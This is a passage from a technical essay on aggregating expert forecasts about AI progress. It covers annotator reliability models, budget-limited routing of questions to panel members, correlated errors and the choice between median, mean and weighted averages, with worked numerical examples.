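Annotators must be better than chance on average. The observed labels would be exactly as likely if every true label were flipped and every annotator's accuracy were one minus its estimated value, so the surveyor has to assume that most people are trying and mostly succeed. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) makes this assumption explicitly, and adds that it holds automatically if the "truth" is defined as what most of the crowd would say. That definition may be acceptable for deciding whether a picture is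 suitable for children, but not for forecasting, where most of the crowd can be wrong.

These models also assume that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. Raykar and colleagues admit that this is not true in general, since almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. When the assumption fails, a model can rank the best annotator last. Suppose that A is right 90% of the time, B is right 60% of the time, C copies B, and the true label is yes for half the items. B and C never disagree, so the model fits the data perfectly by treating both as always right. A agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items, so the model estimates A's accuracy at 58%. Collecting more labels makes these estimates more precise but does not correct them.

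Finally, annotators need enough items in common. If one group labels the first half of a dataset and another group the second half, the model can compare people within each group, but there is no direct evidence about which group is better. Two annotators are too few even if both label every item, because the four possible patterns of yes-or-no labels give only three independent frequencies and the model has five unknowns. Three annotators give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless used Dawid-Skene to combine labels from two language models. It set the starting values from 400 human-labelled items and used a prior that favoured correct answers.

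### From labels to AI forecasts

The most basic difference from labeling is that an AI milestone with a future deadline has no answer yet. Annotators usually agree that a photograph shows a duck because there is a duck in it, but forecasters who agree about 2040 can only be reacting to present evidence and shared assumptions. The model's "true label" is then a refined consensus, and the error tables measure each forecaster's distance from it.

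The model can still mix known and unknown answers when applied to forecasting. Whitehill and colleagues fix the labels of items whose truth is known and let the algorithm estimate the rest. *VGGSounder* (2025), a paper on a labelled collection of video clips, does the same with a trusted subset. A forecasting surveyor could fix the answers to seed questions, and to each milestone as it resolves. Each new outcome would then change the estimated reliability of the people who forecast it, which would change the combined forecasts on open questions. The surveyor could also adapt Raykar's classifier into a statistical model that predicts outcomes from base rates or benchmark trends.

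Error tables need a short list of possible answers, but forecasts are probabilities, dates or scores. Rounding probabilities to yes or no would treat forecasts of 5% and 45% as the same. Sorting them into five ranges keeps more information but gives each respondent's error table eight unknowns instead of two. The tables soon become impractical for numerical answers. *Best-of-∞* (2025) notes that a mathematics test with answers from 0 to 999 would need a table with 1,000 rows.

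Raykar and colleagues have a version for numbers, which they designed for tasks such as measuring growths on medical scans. It replaces the error table with a single error variance v(i) for each annotator and alternates between two calculations:

consensus on item q = average of the answers, weighted by 1/v(i)

v(i) = average squared distance between annotator i's answers and the consensus

This would work for dates or benchmark scores on a common scale. A respondent whose typical error is 5 points would get four times the weight of one whose typical error is 10. But v(i) is a proxy score measured against a weighted crowd, so it has the same weakness when the crowd is wrong. People near the consensus also gain weight, which pulls the consensus closer to them, and one respondent can end up with almost all the weight. A surveyor should therefore set a minimum for v(i). The separation of bias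 from competence carries over more easily. If resolved questions show that someone's dates are consistently five years too late, the surveyor can subtract five years.

Experts also answer far fewer questions than annotators do. In one of the datasets that Raykar and colleagues used, 164 people supplied ten labels for each of 800 items, an average of 49 per person. A LEAP panelist would take at least eight months to receive that many questions. Everyone on a panel like LEAP receives the same questions, so their answers overlap, but there are too few questions to estimate an error table for each person, let alone a separate one for each topic. The surveyor can still estimate one skill number per person, or one error table for a whole group such as economists, and use a prior to pull individual estimates towards the group's average.

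The strength of the prior should reflect evidence. *VGGSounder* gives its in-house experts the equivalent of 50 correct answers, so the model starts with a high estimate of their accuracy. An expert who then correctly labelled only two of six items whose true answer was yes would still have an estimated sensitivity of about 93%. That may be reasonable for people labelling video clips. In forecasting, such a strong prior would mostly keep the estimated skill of reputed experts high even when they performed poorly, since advanced degrees and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy among Good Judgment Project members.

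The hardest difference to handle is that AI experts read the same papers, benchmark results and model announcements. Suppose ten respondents each give a milestone a 70% chance. If the surveyor treated these forecasts as ten independent yes votes, each with 70% accuracy, the combined odds would be (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. But if all ten based their forecasts on the same report, the combined forecast should still be 70%. The log-odds formula is correct only for the evidence that respondents do not share, and the surveyor cannot tell from the forecasts alone how much of the evidence that is.

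The method of Welinder and colleagues, adapted to forecasts, could reveal schools of thought within a panel, such as one camp expecting fast progress and another expecting slow progress, and show which respondents belong to each. A surveyor could then avoid counting twenty members of one camp as twenty separate pieces of evidence. The surveyor would still need resolved questions to learn which camp is more accurate.

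## Routing questions to respondents under a fixed budget

Surveyors can weight answers by reliability only after paying for them. Estimating reliability before sending the questions can save more money, because the surveyor can then choose who receives which question. Most of the theory of routing comes from crowdsourcing, where an early result was that clever assignment hardly helps if annotators come and go anonymously.

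### Random assignment

Karger and colleagues begin with a scheme that uses no information about anyone. The client decides how many annotators should label each item and how many items each annotator should get, then draws the pairings at random. Once the labels are in, a program counts yes as +1 and no as −1 and alternates between two sums:

score of an item = sum of its labels, each multiplied by the annotator's weight

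weight of an annotator = sum of their labels, each multiplied by the item's score

Annotators whose labels match the current scores gain weight, much as in the Dawid-Skene model. When the program calculates an annotator's weight for an item, it leaves out their label on that item, so the label can't increase its own weight. The sign of the final score gives the estimated label.

The cost depends on the crowd through a single number, the average of (2p − 1)², where p is an annotator's accuracy. Call this number crowd quality. Someone who flips a coin adds nothing to it. To reach an error rate of ε, the number of labels per item has to grow in proportion to

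ln(1/ε) / crowd quality.

Crowd quality is 0.04 if every annotator is right 60% of the time and 0.36 if every annotator is right 80% of the time. The more accurate crowd therefore needs about a ninth as many labels. Cutting the error rate of the combined answers from 10% to 1% only doubles the number of labels needed. With majority voting, that number can grow with the square of 1/(crowd quality), which means many more labels when most annotators are poor.

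The iterative method needs enough labels per task to beat majority voting. In a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 28 people compared colours in 50 tasks, and their crowd quality was about 0.175. The theory predicted that the method would overtake majority voting at about five labels per task, but it did so at about eight.

Karger and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of labels needed grows in the same way whether a client assigns questions at random or uses early labels to choose later assignments. The result leaves room for adaptive assignment to save a constant factor, and even halving the cost would be useful to a surveyor. The number of labels they prove sufficient for random assignment is more than 60 times the number they prove necessary.

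The proof also assumes that the client can't tell who the next annotator is and never gets the same annotator twice. Suppose that 20% of annotators are always right and the rest flip coins. Under random assignment, an item labeled only by coin-flippers gets a random label, even if the client later finds out who they were. Reducing the error rate to 1% therefore takes 18 labels per item. If the client could find a reliable annotator and use them again, one label per item would be enough.

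Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this assumption and conclude that adaptive schemes need a reputation system for annotators. A standing panel such as LEAP could support one, because the surveyor knows each member by name and surveys them every month. No forecaster is always right, so the savings will be far smaller than in the example.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

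The negative result also assumes that all items are equally hard. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) drops this assumption and gives each item an easiness between 0 and 1. An easiness of 1 means that perfect annotators would all give the same label, and 0 means that they would split evenly.

If the client fixes all assignments in advance, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(easiness of the hardest item), because every item has to get enough labels for the worst case. With adaptive assignment, it grows with the average of 1/easiness. If half the items have an easiness of 1 and the other half 0.25, 1/easiness is 4 for the hardest items and 2.5 on average, so fixed assignment needs about 1.6 times as many labels as adaptive assignment, ignoring constant factors. A few very hard items increase this ratio. In another example distribution,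 where a fifth of the items have an easiness of only 0.04, it is 3.7.

Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Collect a few labels on every open item and calculate a confidence score for each.
2. Settle the items whose scores pass a threshold, and never ask about them again.
3. Carry the rest into the next round, with more labels per item.

Khetan and Oh's algorithm can be useful even when the client knows nothing about individual annotators. But they define the true label as the one most of the crowd would choose. Applied to forecasts, their method would spend extra money on questions where respondents disagree, to estimate the panel's opinion more precisely. It would treat a question as easy if all the respondents agreed, even if they were all wrong.

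### Testing first, then assigning

The most direct way to use a standing panel is to test its members and then match them to questions. *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan, 2013) presents an algorithm for doing this. It divides items into types and assumes that an annotator's accuracy can vary by type. For each type, the client has some test items with known answers.

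An annotator with accuracy p on a type of item contributes (2p − 1)² units of information per label. Ho and colleagues show that a weighted vote has an error rate of at most ε once the units on an item add up to 2 × ln(1/ε). About six units are enough for an error rate of at most 5%, and ten annotators with 90% accuracy or 38 with 70% accuracy can supply them. The client must collect enough units on every item with as few labels as possible, without exceeding the number of items each annotator will accept.

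The algorithm solves this problem with prices:

1. Test a sample of annotators on every type of item.
2. Use their results to calculate a price per unit of information for each item. The price is high where good annotators are scarce.
3. Test each new annotator, and calculate the value of giving them each item as units × price − 1, where the 1 is the cost of a label.
4. Give the annotator the items with the highest values, up to their limit, and skip any with a negative value.
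5. Combine the labels by weighted vote.

Prices matter because the best person for one question may be more useful on another. In an invented example, an annotator supplies 0.6 units on mathematics, where the price is 2, and 0.3 units on robotics, where the price is 5. The values are 0.2 for mathematics and 0.5 for robotics, so robotics takes priority even though the annotator is better at mathematics. The method can also handle different fees, which would suit a panel like LEAP, where a superforecaster's fixed fee is half an expert's.

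Testing respondents can use up much of a fixed budget. To be 95% sure of estimating someone's accuracy to within ten percentage points, Ho and colleagues' formula requires 185 test items for each type. The formula is conservative, but a standard approximation still gives nearly 100. In their simulations, each of 390 annotators took only 20 test items, which used 7,800 labels out of total budgets of 10,000 to 30,000.

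In the simulations, testing annotators was worth the expense when they differed in ability. When every annotator was right 64% of the time, testing did worse than random assignment with Karger's inference method, because no annotator was better than another. When half the annotators guessed at random and the other half were right 70% of the time, testing did better than random assignment. Random assignment performed almost identically in both cases because crowd quality was the same. Testing also helped when there were two or three types of item and each annotator was competent at only one.

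A surveyor may want to send a respondent questions on a topic where the respondent has no test results. In *Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization*, Jung and Lease (2013) predict a worker's accuracy on new tasks from their accuracy on past ones. This method requires past results for enough people on enough topics, which would take years to collect for a panel of AI experts.

### Learning as answers arrive

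Testing every respondent before assigning any questions is wasteful if a few answers are enough to show that a respondent is poor at forecasting. The alternative is to keep learning about respondents during the survey, as in the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler with a limited number of coins must divide them between trying out slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the one that looks best.

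A common solution is to add a margin for uncertainty to each machine's average payout and play the machine with the highest total. Suppose forecaster A has beaten the average by 0.03 Brier points over 50 questions, with a margin of 0.02, while forecaster B has beaten it by 0.01 over five questions, with a margin of 0.07. The next question goes to B, whose total is 0.08 against A's 0.05. If B does badly, both B's average and margin fall, and A soon has the higher total again. If fees differ, the surveyor can divide each forecaster's total by their fee. The surveyor keeps assigning questions this way until the money runs out.

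*Task Selection for Bandit-Based Task Assignment in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2015) builds on a bandit method for choosing workers and compares ways of choosing the task as well. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* adds a limit on the share of tasks that each person or AI system can take, and reports consistent gains over fixed assignment. A panel needs such a limit because otherwise the top-ranked member would receive every question.

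Bandit methods need quick feedback, however. Ho and colleagues point out that the client cannot tell whether a label is correct until other people have labelled the same item. In forecasting, the outcome may not be known until 2030. A surveyor could use proxy scores instead, but people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's would then answer more of the next wave's questions, moving the crowd forecast further towards their views.

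Another approach is to estimate the value of one more answer. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, illustrate it with an example of three items and enough money for one more label. They assume that, before any labels arrive, the share of the crowd that would answer yes is equally likely to take any value.

| Item | Labels so far | Chance that the leading label is right | Change if the next label is yes | Change if it is no | Expected change |
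|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes | 0.875 | +0.063 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 2 | yes, no | 0.500 | +0.188 | +0.188 | +0.188 |
| 3 | yes | 0.750 | +0.125 | −0.250 | 0 |

The label should go to item 2. One more label on item 1 or item 3 can't reverse the current decision, so its expected value is zero, although it may change how confident the client is.

These zeros cause trouble when the budget covers many labels. Once every tie is broken, the rule assigns no value to any single label, and a program that resolves ties by taking the first item on the list will label only that item from then on. Looking many steps ahead would solve the problem, but the calculation grows exponentially with the budget. Chen and colleagues instead score each item by the better of its two possible changes, which in the table would be 0.063, 0.188 and 0.125. This score is always positive and shrinks as labels accumulate,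 so every item eventually receives more labels. With an unlimited budget, the method labels every item correctly, provided that most of the crowd is right. An extended version chooses the item and the annotator together.

Forecasts that the surveyor averages don't have this problem, because every additional answer makes the average a little more precise. If individual errors on a question have variance v and the surveyor already has n answers, the next one reduces the variance of the average by

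v/n − v/(n + 1) = v / (n(n + 1)).

In a hypothetical example, a question with v = 0.04 and four answers would gain 0.002 from a fifth, while one with v = 0.09 and nine answers would gain 0.001 from a tenth. The next answer should therefore go to the first question, even though respondents disagree more about the second.

### Two-stage routing by topic

Updating after every answer is awkward when a survey goes out to the whole panel at once. Zhou, Cabreros and Singh (2016), in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings*, propose a method closer to survey practice. The surveyor spends half the budget on random assignments, uses the answers to estimate how reliable each person is on each topic, and spends the other half on the people who seem most reliable for each question. The surveyor can make these remaining assignments all at once (the one-shot version) or collect one more answer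 per question, update the estimates, and repeat until the budget runs out (the dynamic version).

Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 100 questions on two topics. The dynamic version made significantly fewer errors than random assignment when budgets were small, and both were highly accurate when budgets were large. The one-shot version sometimes did worse than random assignment, so relying on a single early round of estimates is risky.

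The budgets in the main comparison ranged from 5 to 20 answers per question, or 0.5 to 2 answers per user. Half of such a budget can reveal very little about any one person, so it is hard to credit the gain to topic-specific knowledge of the users, and some of it may come from the repeated updating. An AI panel collects more answers per person, with a few hundred people each answering several questions a month. Two-stage routing would be easier to justify there, especially if the first stage covered several waves and included resolved questions.

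### Letting respondents pass questions on

Panel members may know who is well informed about a topic even when the surveyor does not. Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2012), in *Task Routing for Prediction Tasks*, designed payments that encourage them to use this knowledge. A question starts with one person, who updates its probability and passes it to someone else, who does the same, for a fixed number of steps. In the simplest version, a respondent's payment is

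(1 − α) × own score + α × next person's score − previous person's score,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 and the scores come from a proper scoring rule on which higher is better. Respondents therefore earn money both for improving the forecast and for finding someone who can improve it further.

For example, let the score be 1 minus the squared error, and let α be 0.5. You receive a question at 50%, raise it to 60% and pass it to a colleague who raises it to 90%. If the event happens, the three forecasts score 0.75, 0.84 and 0.99, and you earn 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.165. If your colleague had left the forecast at 60%, you would have earned 0.09.

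Zhang and colleagues prove that honest updates and passing the question to the best-informed person form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating if everyone else follows this strategy. This holds when everyone can reach everyone else and knows how much information each person has. If people can pass questions only to their own contacts, it may be best to choose a poorly informed person who knows an expert. Finding the best path through a large network is computationally hard, so they designed payments that require people to look only two or three steps ahead.

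In simulated networks of 100 people, a tenth held 46 pieces of evidence each and the rest held one. When each person had ten contacts, passing the question to the best-informed contact collected 150 to 227 pieces in ten steps, depending on the shape of the network. Looking three steps ahead when choosing a contact collected 227 to 278. Random passing would collect at most 55 on average.

The simulation treats every piece of evidence as new, but AI researchers who pass a question among themselves may have read the same papers. The method also replaces several separate forecasts with one that everyone has seen and edited, so an early mistake can influence all the later updates. Because payments depend on the outcome, respondents to a question about 2040 would not be paid until 2040. A surveyor could use only the method's useful idea by asking panel members to name the best person for each question.

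### Choosing questions and respondents together

Survey researchers have recently begun to choose questions and respondents jointly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, aim to predict the answers of a whole group while asking only some of its members. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model predicts how every member would answer each candidate question, and the program picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the group most.
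2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from links between people, traits and answers, places similar members close together. The program divides them into clusters and selects the person at the centre of each.
3. The selected people answer the question.
4. The network fills in everyone else's answers, and the next round uses both the real and the predicted ones.

The tests used three datasets: CES, a survey of US voters; OpinionQA, a collection of public opinion questions; and Twin-2K, which covers the economic preferences, biases and personalities of about 2,000 people. Ding and colleagues trained the models on people from the US South and tested them on people from the West. They measured accuracy in predicting answers to five questions that the program never asked.

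On CES, with 10% of members answering in each round, the method was 17.1% more accurate in relative terms than the best alternative after one round and 12.6% more accurate after four. Filling in missing answers with a language model alone did not reliably help, so the links between people were important. Planning several steps ahead made almost no difference to accuracy. After four rounds with a 10% budget, accuracy was 48.8% when the program looked one step ahead and 48.5% when it looked further. Raising the budget to 50% increased accuracy with one-step planning only to 50.7%.

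In an AI survey, this method could estimate what the whole panel would say from a fraction of the answers, so a surveyor could cover more questions for the same money. But the method selects typical people and predicts opinions, which have no right answer. Predicting an expert's answer adds no new evidence about AI, and the answers of respondents with unusual but accurate views are especially hard to predict.

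Related methods shorten the questionnaire for each person. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) compare a respondent with a set of AI-generated personas to choose the next question. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) also stop the survey once the best remaining question is expected to add only a small fraction of the information expected from the first. On the World Values Survey, their program stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in predicting a person's other answers. A forecasting survey could similarly skip a question about 2031 if the respondent's answer about 2028 made the 2031 answer predictable.

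### When testing pays

Each answer used for a test leaves one fewer for the questions the surveyor cares about. Suppose each of these questions would get n answers without tests, and that the part of each answer's error that respondents do not share has variance v. Averaging the answers reduces this variance to v/n. The calculation leaves out the shared error because routing cannot remove it.

Now let the surveyor spend a share s of the budget on tests and send the real questions only to the top scorers. Their results suggest that their individual error variance is a fraction g below average. Some of this lead is luck, so the expected lasting lead is g × r, where r is the shrinkage factor. Each question now gets (1 − s)n answers, and the individual error of the average becomes

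(1 − g × r) × v / ((1 − s) × n).

This is smaller than v/n only if

g × r > s.

For example, if g is 0.3 and r is 0.5 (both invented values), testing helps only if it costs less than 15% of the budget. The individual error variance falls by about 6% if testing costs 10% of the budget, and rises by about 6% if it costs 20%.

If the same panel answers several waves of the survey, the surveyor can reuse its test results. When the cost is spread evenly over W waves, the condition becomes g × r > s/W, where s is still a share of one wave's budget. With the same inputs and four waves, the surveyor could spend up to 60% of one wave's budget on tests. If the top scorers' lead shrank by a tenth from each wave to the next, the limit would be 52%.

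The surveyor can't choose s and r separately, because a shorter test is less reliable. If the noise on one question has 25 times the variance of lasting skill, as in the earlier illustration, r is m/(m + 25) after m test questions. An r of 0.5 therefore takes 25 questions, more than four times what a LEAP member answers in a month. With six questions per person, a single test question would use 17% of the budget and give an r of just 0.04. Since g cannot exceed 1, g × r could not exceed 4%, so the test could not make up for the questions it used within that wave.

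A longer test raises r but lowers g, because luck makes up less of the top scorers' apparent lead. The next table shows both effects, assuming that g is 0.30 after 25 questions, that skill and noise follow bell curves, and that the budget pays for an average of six answers per panel member per month. All these inputs are invented. The last two columns show the change in individual error variance after accounting for the cost of testing.

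| Test questions per person | g | r | g × r | Results used for one year | Results used for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −2% | −6% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 | +3% | −7% |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | +30% | −4% |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.17 | +171% | +8% |

Short tests do best here, even though they measure skill poorly. The largest gain in the table is 7%, which the surveyor would also get by buying about 8% more answers. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that skill lasts for three years, whereas rankings in the Good Judgment Project changed a lot from one season to the next. The gain also depends on the top scorers being willing to answer more questions than before. If skill on one topic is a poor predictor of skill on another, the surveyor also has to divide the test questions among topics, and ten questions spread over LEAP's five categories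 would leave two for each.

Even a small lasting lead is worth using if the tests take nothing extra from the budget, because s is then close to zero. For example, a survey may already ask about next quarter's benchmark scores, and those questions can be used to measure reliability when they resolve. A recruit from a forecasting tournament may also already have a hundred scored forecasts.

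## Shared errors and the number of respondents per question

Routing and testing reduce only the errors that respondents make individually. The errors they share remain however well the surveyor chooses people, and these limit how many answers to one question are worth buying.

### When more respondents stop helping

Suppose that n respondents answer a question, that each one's error has variance v, and that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of c. "Error" here means distance from the outcome, so it includes any tendency to be wrong in the same direction. The sum of the errors has n variance terms of size v and n(n − 1) covariance terms of size c × v. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

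(n × v + n(n − 1) × c × v) / n² = v × (c + (1 − c)/n).

The term (1 − c)/n shrinks as respondents join, but c does not. The table gives the error variance of the average as a multiple of v.

| Respondents | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
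| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 to 50 respondents lowers the variance of their average forecast only from 0.60v to 0.51v. Adding more respondents cannot bring it below 0.5v, the variance for two people whose errors are independent.

The surveyor can't see shared errors in the answers, because an error that everyone makes doesn't add to the variance among respondents, which is expected to be (1 − c)v. With 50 respondents and a correlation of 0.5, the usual standard error calculation would put the variance of the mean at 0.5v/50 = 0.01v. The true variance is 0.51v, so the reported margin of error would be about seven times too small.

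The surveyor can estimate c from resolved questions. In a large panel, c is roughly the squared error of the average forecast divided by the average squared error of the individual forecasts. If those figures were 0.12 and 0.20 (invented values), c would be about 0.6. But if twenty resolved questions all depended on the same surprise in AI progress, they would provide closer to one independent observation than twenty.

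### More respondents or more questions

LEAP's second wave put every question to 277 experts. If any two experts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average forecast would be 0.502 times that of a single expert. With 25 experts it would be 0.52 times, less than 4% higher, and the same total number of answers would cover 11 times as many questions.

Questions also take work to write and resolve. Let k be the cost of preparing one, measured in answers, and let D be the expected squared error of the forecast that the surveyor would use without a survey. A budget worth B answers then pays for B/(n + k) questions, and the total reduction in squared error is

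B/(n + k) × (D − v × (c + (1 − c)/n)).

This example uses invented values, with D equal to 2v and c equal to 0.5. If preparing a question costs nothing, the total is largest with one respondent per question. If preparing a question costs as much as 20 answers, the best number is three. If it costs as much as 100 answers, or $3,000 at LEAP's rough cost of $30 per answer, the best number is six.

These small numbers are appropriate only if the surveyor has enough questions of equal value and cares only about the accuracy of the combined forecasts. One respondent per question would leave no protection against a misreading. A surveyor who wants to report how far experts disagree also needs many more people. If half the panel holds some view, the standard error of the estimated share is 10 percentage points with a sample of 25 and 3 points with a sample of 277. Comparing economists with computer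 scientists requires enough respondents in each group. Still, a surveyor with a panel of several hundred could divide the questions among random subgroups of 25 to 50 and lose very little accuracy.

### Small, select crowds

If extra answers add so little, the money may be better spent on more accurate answers. The Good Judgment Project tested this in its final season. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, compares superforecasters with crowds of other forecasters on the same 136 questions. The crowds were more than three times as large as the superforecaster group. The project had identified the superforecasters in earlier seasons, so luck on these questions did not affect their selection.

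Some participants gave probabilities in teams. Others traded alone in prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. The table gives Brier scores for the combined forecasts, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| | Other forecasters | Superforecasters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team forecasts | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |
| Prediction markets | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |

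The choice between teams and markets made no significant difference. Elaborate weighting also did not make up for a less skilled crowd. For the larger team crowd, Atanasov and colleagues used only the most recent forecasts, gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a typical one, and pushed the result away from 50%. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts still had a 15% lower Brier score.

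The market result also shows how superforecasters perform outside their elite teams. All 122 superforecasters in the market worked individually, and 82 of them had traded in ordinary markets the season before. The superforecasters' advantage over other traders was nearly as large as their advantage in teams, which is encouraging for a surveyor whose respondents answer alone. However, traders see the current price, so they learn something from one another that survey respondents do not.

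In the team forecasts, both crowds were almost equally well calibrated. The superforecasters did better because their probabilities differed more between events that happened and events that didn't.

Selecting more accurate respondents can make the average forecast less accurate if their errors are more strongly correlated. In an invented example, 50 respondents each have an error variance of v, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, so their average has an error variance of 0.51v. The surveyor keeps the best ten, whose individual error variance is 20% lower. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average falls to 0.8 × 0.55v = 0.44v. If they all read the same sources and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, it rises to 0.8 × 0.73v = 0.58v.

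### What a respondent adds to the group

A less accurate respondent can therefore be worth more than another accurate one. Suppose the surveyor has an answer from respondent A, whose error variance is 1, and can afford one more. B also has an error variance of 1, but B's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with A's. C's error variance is 1.5, and C's errors are unrelated to A's. The error variance of each pair's average is

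A and B: (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.90

A and C: (1 + 1.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

C would remain the better choice up to an error variance of 2.6, which is more than two and a half times B's.

Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, use this idea to weight respondents. They measure a respondent's contribution by comparing the crowd's score with and without that person, averaged over resolved questions. They give no weight to people with negative contributions and weight the others based on their contributions.

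In an invented example, four people forecast a benchmark score of 50 on average, and the outcome is 70. A fifth forecast of 65 moves the average to 53 and cuts its squared error from 400 to 289. A fifth forecast of 100 would instead move the average to 60 and cut the squared error to 100, so it helps the crowd more even though it is 30 points off and the forecast of 65 is only 5 points off. If the outcome is 40, the forecast of 100 raises the crowd's squared error from 100 to 400, while the forecast of 65 raises it only to 169. A measure of how much each person improves the crowd's average therefore has to cover periods of both fast and slow progress, as a measure of past accuracy does.

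Budescu and Chen tested the weights on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. The weighted forecasts were better than both unweighted forecasts and forecasts weighted by each person's own accuracy. The result also held for economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, whose forecasters are closer to a panel of professionals. They attributed the improvement to identifying people who consistently outperformed the crowd, so differing from the others helps only when it adds information they lack.

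Like past accuracy, contribution weights cannot be calculated until questions resolve. A proxy score is available earlier, but it would penalise the respondents whose disagreement with the crowd is valuable.

### The plain median

Most AI surveys report a median, which ignores all of this information. Its main advantage is that a few absurd answers barely change it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents estimated the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For the automation of all occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000.

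This protection adds little to the error variance when errors are correlated. If individual errors follow a bell curve, taking the median of a large panel instead of the mean multiplies the individual part of the variance by about 1.57 but does not change the shared part. With 50 respondents and a correlation of 0.5, the total variance rises from 0.51v to 0.516v. With five respondents, it rises from 0.60v to 0.64v.

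Averaging probabilities also avoids the enormous numbers of years, because no probability can exceed 100%. AI Impacts used this method to combine respondents' curves. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median curve started below the average curve and later rose above it, so the median gave a more confident forecast. He prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

The median can also be unstable when a panel splits into camps. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought full automation of occupations almost impossible and another who thought it almost certain. Suppose 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps from 5% to 95%, while the average moves only from 49% to 51%. A surveyor should report both camps when a panel is divided.

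Another option is to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing 1% with 0.1% barely lowers it, to 5.05%. Averaging log odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Whether that is better depends on how much respondents who give extreme probabilities know. The method fails on the AI Impacts data because many fitted curves reach values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result.

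### Learning weights from past questions

A surveyor can learn the best weights from past forecasts and outcomes only with a good estimate of the correlations between experts' errors, and a short record gives a poor one. Suppose A has an error variance of 1 and B has one of 4. The best weight for B is 0.14 if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, zero if it is 0.5, and −0.33 if it is 0.8, because B's answer is then mainly useful for showing which way A is wrong. An observed correlation of 0.6 over 20 questions is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the surveyor would not know whether to add B's forecast or subtract it.

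Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, prove how hard the general problem is. In their model, each of n experts sees a private signal with m possible values and reports an honest probability for a yes-or-no event. For each past question, the surveyor has every expert's forecast and the outcome. The goal is to find a rule for combining forecasts whose results have an expected squared difference of at most ε from those of the best possible rule.

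If the experts' signals can be related in any way at all, the number of past questions required grows at least in proportion to

m^(n − 2) / ε,

leaving out logarithmic factors. When signals have just two values, each extra expert doubles this number. The factor m^(n − 2) is 256 for ten experts and 262,144 for twenty. The surveyor has to learn what each combination of forecasts means, and there are exponentially many combinations.

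If the experts' signals are independent once the outcome is known, a number of questions proportional to 1/ε² is enough, regardless of how many experts there are. The best rule for combining their forecasts then has a known form, and only the base rate, meaning how often such events happen, must be learned. Suppose the base rate is 20% and two experts each say 50%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Because the evidence is independent, together it multiplies the odds by 16, to 4:1, or 80%.

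The exponential result applies to the best rule of any kind in the worst case. A surveyor who uses a weighted average has far fewer unknowns to estimate, but 50 respondents still have 1,275 variances and covariances. Lin and Chen point out that past studies of forecast combination often had between 24 and 100 questions. This may help explain the forecast combination puzzle, which is that plain averages often beat sophisticated methods. Lin and Chen's model also assumes that future questions resemble past ones, which makes learning easier than it would be in an AI survey. With few past questions, it is safer to estimate one correlation for the whole panel, or one within camps and one between them, than a separate one for every pair of respondents.

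Comparing forecasts can provide information even without outcomes. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two perfectly calibrated weather forecasters. The first forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. The second forecasts 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. Both can be calibrated only if it rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last thirds of the period and never in the middle third, which neither forecaster could have identified alone. The method requires calibrated forecasts, but many experts are not calibrated on seed questions.

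### Asking for more than a forecast

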